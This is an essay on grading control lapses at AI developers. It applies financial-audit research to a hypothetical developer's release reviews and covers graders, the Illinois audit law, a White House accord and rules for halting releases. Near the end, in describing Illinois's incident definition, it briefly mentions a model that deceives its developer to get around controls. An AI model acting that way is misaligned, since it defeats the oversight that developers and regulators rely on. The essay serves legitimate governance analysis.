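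DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, report a similar imbalance. PCAOB inspectors found inadequate testing of controls in 17 percent of the audits they inspected, and a failure to assess how serious a known weakness was in only 2 percent. Even a perfect scale would not have helped auditors grade weaknesses they never found. The 2 percent figure may understate lenient grading, however, because inspectors examine how auditors reached an opinion and, in this sample, never criticized an auditor for failing to call the controls ineffective.

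Calvin attributes part of the delay to time pressure. An auditor who finds one weakness near the filing deadline has to decide whether to look for others, and the standards let her postpone the extra tests until the next audit. Weaknesses that auditors newly reported the following year were associated with misstatements in the current year, which suggests that they already existed then.

When auditors do grade a fault, the company's own grade can sway them. *Reducing Management's Influence on Auditors' Judgments* (Earley, Hoffman and Joe, 2008) reports an experiment in which management's earlier classification of control problems influenced how auditors assessed them. The experiment's design allowed the researchers to conclude that the effect was unintentional. People find it hard to ignore what they have already read. The influence weakened when auditors had to explicitly assess the problem's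 likelihood and magnitude and write both down.

Internal auditors also have to grade faults that lie with the people above them. Gramling and Schneider (2018), in *Effects of reporting relationship and type of internal control deficiency*, gave internal auditors a case in which the fault was either in one process or in the "tone at the top", the example set by senior leaders. The auditors reported either to management or to the audit committee. They were less likely to call the fault a material weakness when it concerned the leaders, although such a fault can affect every process in the company. They were also somewhat more lenient about the process fault when they reported to management. However, reporting to the committee may discourage internal auditors from saying that the committee itself is the weakness. Participants' pay and jobs were not at risk, so the experiment may understate the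 pressure in a real company.

Money also appears to affect whether companies disclose a weakness. In Rice and Weber's sample, companies were less likely to disclose an existing weakness if they needed outside capital, were larger, paid their auditors more for non-audit services, or used one of the largest audit firms. They were more likely to disclose one if they were in poor financial health, had recently changed their managers or auditor, or had an auditor who put in more work. These are correlations among companies that eventually restated their financial statements. Large audit firms might look worse in such a sample only because they prevent the simpler misstatements, and Rice and Weber urge caution about that comparison.

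Reporting a control weakness can even count against a company. According to the American Accounting Association, Rice, Weber and Wu found that penalties were more likely for restating companies that had already reported control weaknesses than for those that had not. A manager who has reported a weakness can hardly claim later that they didn't know about it. Franzel had also heard that auditors struggle to convince a client that it has a material weakness when there is no misstatement to point to.

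### What a reported weakness is still worth

Studies that start from restatements make auditors look worse than they are, because a company that repairs a weakness in time never enters the sample. Suppose 100 companies each have a material weakness and the auditors find half of them. Cunningham cites an early study in which 59 percent of companies that reported a weakness corrected it within a year. If companies repair 60 percent of the 50 reported weaknesses before any error occurs, 20 remain, alongside the 50 that nobody found. If each of these is equally likely to cause a misstatement, the share of misstatements that follow a report is

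20 / (20 + 50) ≈ 29 percent.

Rice and Weber's 32.4 percent is therefore consistent with auditors finding slightly more than half of all weaknesses. Choudhary likewise took the rarity of reported weaknesses before errors as a sign that control audits were working. This explanation doesn't account for the clean opinions after a known error.

There is also direct evidence linking the grades to later fraud. Accounting Today's *Internal control weaknesses correlate with financial fraud* describes a study of 14,000 auditors' opinions on large and midsized companies. Reports of a material weakness preceded almost 30 percent of the frauds that came to light within the next three years. Most of the reports were not followed by a fraud revelation, so they are better treated as a reason to look closer than as an accusation. Companies are supposed to report material weaknesses even when they have not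 identified a material misstatement, and the SEC's *Remarks before the 2015 AICPA National Conference* (2015) noted that such reports had increased for the second year running.

Franzel's figures show a strong association between restatements and the most severe grade, but it is less useful because auditors usually knew about the error by the time they gave the grade. In 2014, 231 companies received an adverse opinion, which means the auditor found at least one material weakness. If 24 percent of the 438 restating companies were among them, they account for about 105. The other 126 went to 3,436 companies that had not restated, a rate of 3.7 percent. The restating companies were therefore more than six times as likely to receive an adverse opinion.

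Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance center at the University of Delaware, argues that this is too little benefit for the cost. He says the average company budgets $1.6 million and 11,800 hours of work a year for compliance. The GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, looked separately at the outside auditor's fees. Among 96 companies that lost their exemption from an outside examination of their controls, these fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the first year. More fundamentally, Cunningham objects that companies now build controls that are easy to audit, whether or not they work, and that auditors spend hours on documentation that they should spend on difficult accounting judgments. He wants Congress to exempt more low-revenue companies from the requirement and regulators to put accurate accounts ahead of formal opinions on controls. The large audit firms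 reply that examining controls reveals weaknesses that an audit of the accounts alone may miss.

Part of his argument applies to AI developers. An auditor could spend weeks checking signatures on release forms instead of rerunning a suspicious evaluation. But an accountant can check the accounts before investors rely on them, while nobody can examine a model thoroughly enough to make the release review unnecessary. The poor record of early warning is a reason to distrust a clean report and perhaps to spend less on paperwork, but it does not show that a company would be safer if nobody graded the faults that turn up.

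The number of companies given the most severe grade each year is a poor measure of the quality of either controls or graders. Adverse opinions rose from 3.4 percent of auditors' opinions in 2010 to 6.0 percent in 2014, while the PCAOB was pressing auditors to test controls harder. Moss Adams' *Trends in Public Company Material Weaknesses* (2025), which counts assessments by managers as well as auditors, found that over 26 percent of companies reported ineffective controls in 2021. Moss Adams links that peak to the boom in companies that went public by merging with a listed shell. Ideagen's *SOX 404 disclosures* reports that adverse opinions have fallen for two years in a row, largely because newer companies left the market without fixing their controls. Repeat cases made up 76 percent of managers' adverse reports in 2025.

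### Why AI developers will find it harder

Researchers could measure how late the financial grades were because errors in accounts tend to surface. US public companies disclosed 479 restatements in 2024 alone, by Cunningham's count. A dangerous release may never surface at all. With the invented figures used earlier, Tarnbrook's override lets a dangerous release through with a chance of 5.8 percent a year, and one dangerous release in a hundred leads to serious harm. That is one visible disaster in about 1,700 years:

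1 / (0.058 × 0.01) ≈ 1,700.

Even across a hundred such companies, the first harm would take about 17 years on average to occur, and someone would then have to trace it to the model. An auditor could therefore give every override the lowest grade for a whole career without being proved wrong, while one who gave the top grade could seem alarmist for just as long.

Graders of AI safety controls also face pressure at a worse time than financial auditors do. A financial auditor finishes her work after the year has ended, and a late finding may delay a report. A finding about a release review is most useful just before a launch, when the developer may lose its lead over a competitor because of it. Developers also depend heavily on investors, as Anthropic's share sale shows, and Rice and Weber found that companies that needed outside capital disclosed less. If time pressure delays findings in annual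 audits, it will probably delay them more when major releases are only months apart.

Finally, few people can judge the evidence on AI safety controls. Aobdia and colleagues traced unreported weaknesses partly to auditors who lacked expertise in controls, even though auditing has shared rules, examinations and tens of thousands of members. Judging whether a red team's attacks were realistic requires skills found mostly at AI developers and a few research organizations.

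### Four possible graders

**Management** hears about a lapse first and can grade it the same day. Its reputation for leniency is only partly deserved. In 2014, 42.4 percent of companies exempt from an outside examination reported that their own controls were ineffective (Cunningham), while 6.0 percent of auditors' opinions found controls ineffective (Franzel). The exempt companies are smaller and probably have weaker controls, so the gap doesn't show that managers grade more strictly than auditors, but it does show that many managers will report a serious fault. At an AI developer, management could propose a provisional grade as long as the other graders did not see it before setting their own.

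**Internal audit** knows the company and can read every file. Schuett recommends that it report to the board, which is consistent with Gramling and Schneider's results, at least for faults in a single process. Their results also suggest that internal auditors will hesitate over a case like GPT-4 in Bing, where the directors themselves lacked the information to oversee the review, so someone outside the company should grade faults in its leadership.

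Outside auditors can compare one developer with another and have less to fear from any one executive. But they usually arrive late, see only what the company gives them, and want to be rehired.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to having **embedded evaluators**, outsiders who work inside the developer. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic says that its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so that they can watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models. They could therefore see a skipped evaluation while a grade might still change the launch decision. But an evaluator who shares an office with the red team for a year may come to see its shortcuts as normal. Anthropic also has not said that its evaluators will grade lapses, and it acknowledges that standards for their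 access, reporting and funding are not settled.

| Grader | When it learns of a lapse | Likeliest error | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | At once | Too low if the launch depends on it | A provisional grade |
| Internal audit | Within days or weeks | Too low for faults of senior leaders | Faults in a single process |
| Outside auditors | Often after the release | Missed faults, or leniency toward a client | Comparing developers, grading leadership |
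| Embedded evaluators | Possibly before the release | Growing used to local habits | A grade that can still stop a launch |

### Accenture and the problem of the paid grader

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess.

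In Accenture's favor, it can supply many people quickly and is large enough to survive the loss of one client. The managers responsible for the Anthropic account might still worry about losing it. Rice and Weber's finding on fees for other services supports the letter's concern, although it comes from a different profession and doesn't prove that the fees caused the silence. The simplest way for Anthropic to address the concern would be to have a second evaluator without such ties grade the same lapses. Anthropic is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

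A grader's independence depends on who sets the questions and who controls the report, as well as on who pays. METR took no payment for its recent assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. The assessment covered only whether the model could speed up AI research, and METR stated that it did not cover whether the model keeps to its intended goals and limits.

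In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, policy analyst Keller Scholl makes a broader case against paid graders. Scholl is responding to a proposal by the nonprofit Fathom for a government to set safety standards and license private organizations to verify that developers meet them. Certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits. Scholl expects developers to choose the fastest and cheapest verifier that meets the minimum, so a stricter one would lose its clients. The developers' customers may not object, because they would bear only part of the harm if a model proved dangerous.

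Scholl's main precedent is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate packages of loans and could take their business elsewhere if an agency refused the highest rating. The agencies also had government approval. Any penalty for a bad rating was years away and too small to threaten them, while refusing to compete would have lost them business at once. Scholl adds that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of only $745,000.

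The record of financial auditors supports him only in part. Their clients pay them too, but the PCAOB still made them stricter. DeFond and Lennox compared inspection reports with the opinions that the same audit firms later gave, for fiscal years 2010 to 2013. They estimated that the chance of an adverse opinion was 2.0 percent at firms with few criticized control audits (the 10th percentile) and 5.2 percent at firms with many (the 90th). The extra adverse opinions tended to go to clients whose accounts were wrong, which suggests that the auditors had become better at finding weaknesses and not just more cautious. Paid graders can apparently do better if someone who can punish them checks their work, but AI evaluators have no such inspector.

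Another remedy is to assign graders at random, so that developers can't choose lenient ones. Scholl objects that this would destroy the competition that Fathom hopes will lead to better safety tests. That objection is weaker for grading, where consistency matters more than inventing new tests. Random assignment would be difficult in practice because very few organizations could do the work, and several of them already have ties to the developers.

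### Correcting low and late grades

The most direct remedy is to set the grade before anyone knows the outcome. An auditor who graded Tarnbrook's override in the nineteen days between the launch and the end of the evaluation could not have let the good result, or a bad one, influence her grade. If she doesn't see the file until the end of the year, a colleague can remove the result before she reads it. This will not work for a widely reported attack. Early grades rest on less evidence, so the company should let her revise them and should keep both versions, with dates and reasons.

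A second grader helps most if neither grader sees the other's grade, or management's, before grading. Suppose each finds only a third of the serious faults. If they miss faults independently, together they will miss 44 percent (⅔ × ⅔), whereas one grader alone would miss 67 percent. If they start from the same list of controls, their misses will not be independent, because both will overlook whatever the list omits. Given what Aobdia and colleagues found, the second grader should draw up her own list.

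The company should record disagreements and not average them away. Raw agreement can be misleading, because most faults are trivial and any two people will agree about those. Take 40 invented deficiencies. Both graders give two of them the top grade, each gives it to three that the other grades lower, and they agree that the remaining 32 deserve less. They agree on 34 of 40, or 85 percent. But each used the top grade for 12.5 percent of the cases, so even random grading at those rates would produce agreement in

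0.125² + 0.875² ≈ 78 percent.

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the graders achieved:

(0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.3.

A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. The board could see the problem without the formula, because the graders agreed on only two of the eight deficiencies that at least one of them considered most serious. The six disagreements deserve more of the board's time than the 34 agreements.

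Earley and colleagues' experiment supports requiring written reasons for every downgrade, provided the reasons address likelihood and magnitude separately. A useful entry would give the model's grade, the safeguard that justifies lowering it, the test that shows the safeguard works, and the name of whoever proposed the change. Cunningham describes the risk that people learn to produce paperwork that passes inspection. If only downgrades need a reason, a hurried grader may also leave too many faults at the highest grade, so someone should check a few of those.

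Later review can show whether the grades were sound. For an AI developer, the reviewer would have to create the equivalent of a restatement by fully retesting models after release and asking whether the original review should have stopped them. If one of Tarnbrook's 20 releases was dangerous, a random sample of five would include it only a quarter of the time, so the reviewer should retest every release on the higher rungs. She should judge the old grade by the evidence available at the time, and use the new result to look for faults that nobody has found yet.

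Someone also has to check the reviewer. The PCAOB's latest inspection reports on the four largest audit firms, issued in August 2026, show a striking improvement. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) asks whether the firms have improved or a deregulatory SEC has made the inspectors more lenient. By contrast, *Global audit regulators report slight rise in inspection findings in 2025 survey* (Ho, 2026) reports that regulators worldwide found at least one fault in 35 percent of inspected audits in 2025, up from 26 percent in 2022. The two sets of figures cover different firms and countries, so both trends could be real. A reviewer of AI grades could make such changes easier to interpret by regrading the same few old cases every year. If the grades of those cases change, the reviewer's standards have changed.

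## What each grade should trigger

A grade is useful only if somebody has to act on it. In finance, the grade mainly determines who is told about a deficiency, and only the most severe grade leads to a public warning. An AI developer can copy much of this, but it also needs something accountants never had to write, a rule for when to stop releasing models.

### Who hears about a financial deficiency

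Under the PCAOB's AS 2201, the auditor reports every deficiency she finds to management in writing and tells the audit committee she has done so. She can leave out lesser ones that she or the internal auditors have already reported in writing. She also reports significant deficiencies and material weaknesses to the audit committee in writing before she issues her report on the company's controls. If the committee oversees financial reporting badly, she writes to the full board. At the next audit, managers must state in writing which of the problems reported to the committee they have resolved and which remain.

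If there is even one material weakness, the auditor must also give an adverse opinion on the company's controls and identify the weakness in a report addressed to the shareholders as well as the board. If managers left the weakness out of their own assessment, the auditor has to describe it and its actual and potential effect on the accounts. She also discloses whether the weakness affected her opinion of the accounts, since the figures may be correct even though the control was weak.

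The standard does not require a company to stop what it is doing or to finish the repair by a deadline. In the early study that Cunningham cites, about four in ten companies that reported a material weakness had not corrected it within a year. Investors can tolerate this because, once warned, they can sell the shares or pay less for them. The people whom a biological weapon would harm can do very little with a warning. The most severe grade for release controls must therefore trigger a hold on models as well as a warning.

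### How a company shows that it has repaired a weakness

The next annual audit usually settles whether a weakness is gone. A company that doesn't want to wait can hire an auditor to report on that weakness alone, under the PCAOB's *AS 6115*. Managers first name the control objective that the company failed to meet and the controls that now meet it. They then assert in writing, with evidence, that the weakness no longer exists as of a date they choose.

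The auditor needs evidence that the controls are well designed and have worked in practice for long enough to judge them. She can test a daily control within a short period, but she usually has to wait for the next closing to test a control that runs only when the company closes its books. She must conclude either that the weakness exists or that it no longer exists, and she may not give a qualified opinion. If the company restricts her work, she has to withdraw or decline to give an opinion.

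This procedure suits narrow faults. In one of the standard's examples, a company had not reconciled its bank accounts at 50 subsidiaries, and the auditor can check whether it now does. A weak control environment may affect too many objectives to list, so the PCAOB leaves such cases to the annual audit. Tarnbrook could likewise show fairly quickly that it had repaired its override, but if its board had failed to oversee the release review, the whole system would need a fresh audit.

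The procedure is voluntary in finance, but it should be compulsory for top-grade deficiencies in a release review, because a leading developer may make about three major releases between annual audits. The procedure also needs evidence that the repaired control works in practice. In finance, a company can gather that evidence because it keeps closing its books during the repair, but a release control operates only when there is a release. If a developer may not release anything until the repaired control has worked on real releases, it can never release again.

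Rehearsals offer a way out. Suppose Tarnbrook has to show that its independent reviewer no longer approves files with unfinished evaluations. The auditors slip ten dummy files with such gaps into the reviewer's ordinary work, and the reviewer rejects all ten. At 90 percent confidence, the reviewer's miss rate is then no higher than

1 − 0.1^(1/10) ≈ 21 percent.

A 21 percent chance that a reviewer misses a gap is too high for a model that could contribute to a catastrophe. If a second reviewer passes the same test, and the two err independently, the cautious estimate that both would miss a gap falls to about 4 percent (0.21 × 0.21). Tarnbrook could therefore resume its releases with two reviewers, and go back to one after building a longer record on real files.

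### Why the verdict should cover the whole year

A financial auditor grades controls as of year-end, so a weakness that the company repaired earlier may not appear in her opinion. She must also consider what she learns between year-end and the date of her report. She may have to issue an adverse opinion if she finds evidence that the controls were already ineffective at year-end, whereas she adds an explanatory paragraph for a serious problem that arose afterwards.

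A company can still correct its accounts before it publishes them, but a model released in March has been in use ever since. If Tarnbrook had restricted its override at the end of November, a verdict as of 31 December could still be clean, even though 18 of the year's 20 releases, including release 17, would already have gone out if releases were evenly spaced.

Tarnbrook's auditors should therefore report whether the controls work now and, separately, which releases went out while they did not, so that the company can recheck those models. If the override log is reliable, only release 17 needs rechecking. If product leads could have altered the log, the company should recheck every release on rung 3 or above.

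### What Illinois will require

Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Similar earlier laws in California and New York did not require audits. From 1 January 2028, developers of the largest models must hire an auditor every year if their annual revenue is above $500 million. Neither the developer nor the auditor can have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. The rule on financial interests could prevent Accenture from auditing Anthropic if their joint business group counts as one.

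As enacted, the Illinois Act requires the auditor to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its rules on safety frameworks and to describe and explain any "material deviations". The report must also contain "a detailed assessment of the large frontier developer's internal controls". Since the rules require developers to follow their own frameworks, a developer that breaches its framework also deviates from the Act.

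The distinction between material and other deviations is in effect a two-grade scale, but the Act doesn't define "material" or "substantially". The Act requires the audit to be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which gives auditors a reason to borrow from finance. However, it doesn't specify which standards, and materiality in finance depends on what matters to investors.

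An auditor could measure a deviation by how far the developer strayed from its written procedure or by what the deviation could have allowed. By the first measure, six late signatures in 20 releases might be material, while a single override might not. By the second, the override is material and the signatures are not. The second suits the Act better because the Act mainly addresses catastrophic risk, which is also the level of harm that separates rung 3 from rung 2. The auditor could adopt it by treating every top-grade deficiency as a material deviation and explaining this in the account of her methods that the Act also requires. She could include middle-grade deficiencies in the assessment of internal controls, for which the Act sets no materiality threshold.

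Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. A material deviation does not oblige the developer to stop any release. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The Illinois General Assembly's bill, as the Senate passed it, makes the amount "dependent upon the severity of the violation" and applies the penalty to developers that break their own frameworks. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no later amendments. The bill doesn't explain how to measure severity, so the attorney general would need a scale too. For a company with annual revenue just above $500 million, a $1 million penalty is about 0.2 percent of that revenue, so bad publicity will probably be the stronger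 deterrent.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state much sooner, within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York also allows 72 hours and California 15 days, according to Levi and colleagues. But most of the incidents in the Illinois definition involve harm that has already happened, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tarnbrook's override fits none of these descriptions, so the state might not learn of it until the annual audit, possibly more than a year after the release.

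### What the White House accord leaves open

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
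- An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The structure closely resembles the one public companies use for their accounts, but it has no grades. The accord calls every finding an "issue", and the companies promise to remedy them all. Tarnbrook's late signatures and its override would therefore create the same obligation, and a board committee that received forty "issues" would have to rank them itself.

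The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. The National Law Review points out that it does not require companies to publish the audit reports and does not specify what the board committee must do about a serious problem. It also leaves open who the auditors will be and how they will test, as Kumari notes in *US AI accord*. The companies did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, and a common grading scale is an obvious topic for those meetings.

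The signers also accept that it may make sense to turn these steps into law. That would not automatically replace the Illinois audit. Illinois will let a developer follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's rules, but only if it requires equivalent audits and incident reporting. The accord's four layers include no duty to report incidents to a government.

### When to hold back releases

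Neither Illinois nor the White House accord connects an audit finding to the next launch. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, set out three ways for a developer to respond when a reviewer finds that it has not followed its framework:

- **Delay nothing.** The developer keeps its flexibility, which may make a first review more acceptable, but it has little incentive to correct what the reviewer finds.
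- **Delay certain actions until key areas comply.** Before the review, the developer decides which areas are key and which actions it would delay, such as a public launch, use by its own staff or further training.
- **Delay certain actions until every area complies.** This gives the strongest incentive to fix everything, at the highest cost and with the least flexibility.

Even the most demanding package the paper suggests requires compliance only in key areas. Requiring it in every area would suit Tarnbrook badly, since one late signature could hold up an unrelated launch. The paper also warns that a developer eager to resume may accept inadequate repairs, whichever kind of delay it has chosen.

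Key areas are a better basis, but they sort findings by subject instead of severity. Executive sign-off would surely be a key area, so Tarnbrook's late signatures would stop its releases. But if the company had left usage monitoring off its list, a dangerous gap in monitoring would not stop them. The paper also lets the developer ignore findings it disagrees with, and a developer in a hurry to release might reject most of them. It would be safer to start the delay when an independent grader issues a provisional grade, and to let the developer present its objections during the delay.

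The table below shows what should stop at each grade. The 24-hour and 72-hour limits come from Illinois's rules on incidents, and the 30-day limit for publication comes from the state's rule on audit reports. The rest of the table is a proposal, and its time limits are invented.

| Grade | Who hears | How fast | Do releases stop? | Evidence that closes the matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | The responsible team and its manager. The board committee gets a quarterly count | Within 30 days | No | Internal audit confirms the repair at its next check |
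| Middle | Senior management, the board committee and the outside auditor | Within 7 days | No, but a second person repeats the faulty step for models on rungs 3 and 4. If the repair takes more than 60 days, releases of those models stop | Internal audit has tested the new design and seen it work in practice |
| Top | The chief executive, the head of the board committee, the outside auditor, the regulator and the public | 24 hours inside the company and for the auditor, 72 hours for the regulator, 30 days for a public summary unless security requires a delay | Yes, for all models on rungs 3 and 4 that depend on the faulty control. The developer also restricts models that bypassed it | An outside auditor has failed to defeat the repaired control, the developer has rechecked the affected releases, and the board committee has recorded its decision to resume |

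For a rung 4 model, "release" in the last row includes extensive use by the developer's own staff, because a deficiency on that rung can get the top grade even if no outsider can use the model.

Limiting the stop to certain models delays fewer releases. Tarnbrook makes a release about every 18 days, so a six-week stop on everything would hold up two or three. If only five of its 20 yearly releases are on rung 3 or above, the narrower rule would probably hold up one at most. Fewer delays also reduce the pressure on graders to choose a milder grade.

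A stop must not block repairs that protect users, which Tarnbrook's override was originally meant to allow. The company could allow a release that only closes a security hole or removes a capability if two people from outside the product team approve it and the auditors read the file the next day.

Suppose an internal auditor had noticed the false entry for release 17 two days after the launch. By the third day, the chief executive and the head of the board committee would have known, and Tarnbrook would have limited the model to vetted customers. On day 19, the finished evaluation would have cleared the model, and Tarnbrook would have lifted those limits. The stop on other rung 3 models would have continued, because a product lead could still have used the override on the next one. That stop would have ended only after an outside auditor had tried every known way to release a dummy model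 without an evaluation and the reviewers had passed their rehearsals.

### Whether the public should see the grades

The most contentious entry in the table is the public summary. Homewood and colleagues describe several options: disclosing nothing, confirming that a review took place, or publishing a summary or a detailed report with planned repairs. The nuclear industry's international peer reviews are confidential, although a plant may disclose that it has had one. Fuller disclosure gives outsiders more assurance and the developer more reason to fix its faults. It may also ease competition, since a company that can see its rivals following their frameworks is under less pressure to release an untested model. The evidence for these effects comes largely from other industries, because AI developers have had few such reviews.

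Publishing a finding immediately would show attackers where to look. If Tarnbrook had announced on the day of release 9 that it had tested the model's safeguards only in English, anyone could have tried the other five languages. Waiting to publish until the developer has fixed the weakness solves most of this problem. The wait needs a limit, perhaps 90 days, or the developer that repairs its controls most slowly will keep its findings secret the longest. The regulator should still hear of the finding immediately, since customers may go on using the model in the meantime.

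Redaction can protect details that remain sensitive after the repair. Illinois lets developers remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. Readers may still suspect that developers removed passages to avoid embarrassment. An official who had read the full report could reassure them, but the Act guarantees state officials only a redacted copy.

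Reviewers can also leak what they learn. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They also describe an insider at Amazon Web Services who found a flaw during a security compliance review and later used it to access data stored by the bank Capital One. These cases concern access to information, so keeping the grades secret would not have prevented them. Companies can reduce that risk by recording which files reviewers open and by requiring them to read sensitive documents on site without copying them, as the Illinois Act permits.

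Public grades may also make people less candid. Employees may fear retaliation or own shares that gain value with each launch. Lawyers may worry that a written finding will help prove negligence if the company knew of a danger and did nothing. To counter this, the paper suggests anonymous reporting, whistleblower protection, and bonuses for compliance. The bonuses could backfire, because an employee whose pay depends on a clean record has a reason to hide lapses. It would be better to reward employees for reporting lapses.

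The Illinois General Assembly's bill requires large developers to have an anonymous reporting channel and to send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report. Directors and officers see the reports at least quarterly, except those accused in them. The bill protects employees from retaliation only if their job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who noticed Tarnbrook's override might not qualify, but could turn to the state's general Whistleblower Act, which the bill extends to violations of the AI law, according to LegiScan.

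Companies also need a reason to report their own lapses. Reporting a lapse shouldn't lower its grade, but it could reduce the punishment. A regulator could waive the fine if a developer reports a lapse within 72 hours and repairs it on time. The waiver should not cover a company whose leaders ordered the lapse or falsified the records. The Illinois penalty provision does not reduce penalties for self-reporting.

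The most difficult objection to answer is that publishing grades penalizes the developer that searches hardest for deficiencies. Suppose two developers each have ten deficiencies of the most serious grade. One finds and repairs eight, and the other only two. The more diligent developer reports four times as many, although it has two left and its rival has eight. Developers could also publish how many controls they tested and how long each repair took, and a common minimum of outside testing would narrow the gap between their reported counts, but many readers will still look only at those counts.

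A good reason to keep the lower grades out of public view is that minor findings are the most numerous and depend most on how hard somebody searches. A public count of them would mainly reflect the size of the audit budget. Financial auditors report significant deficiencies to the audit committee without announcing them to investors, and a developer's board committee could receive middle-grade findings privately in the same way.
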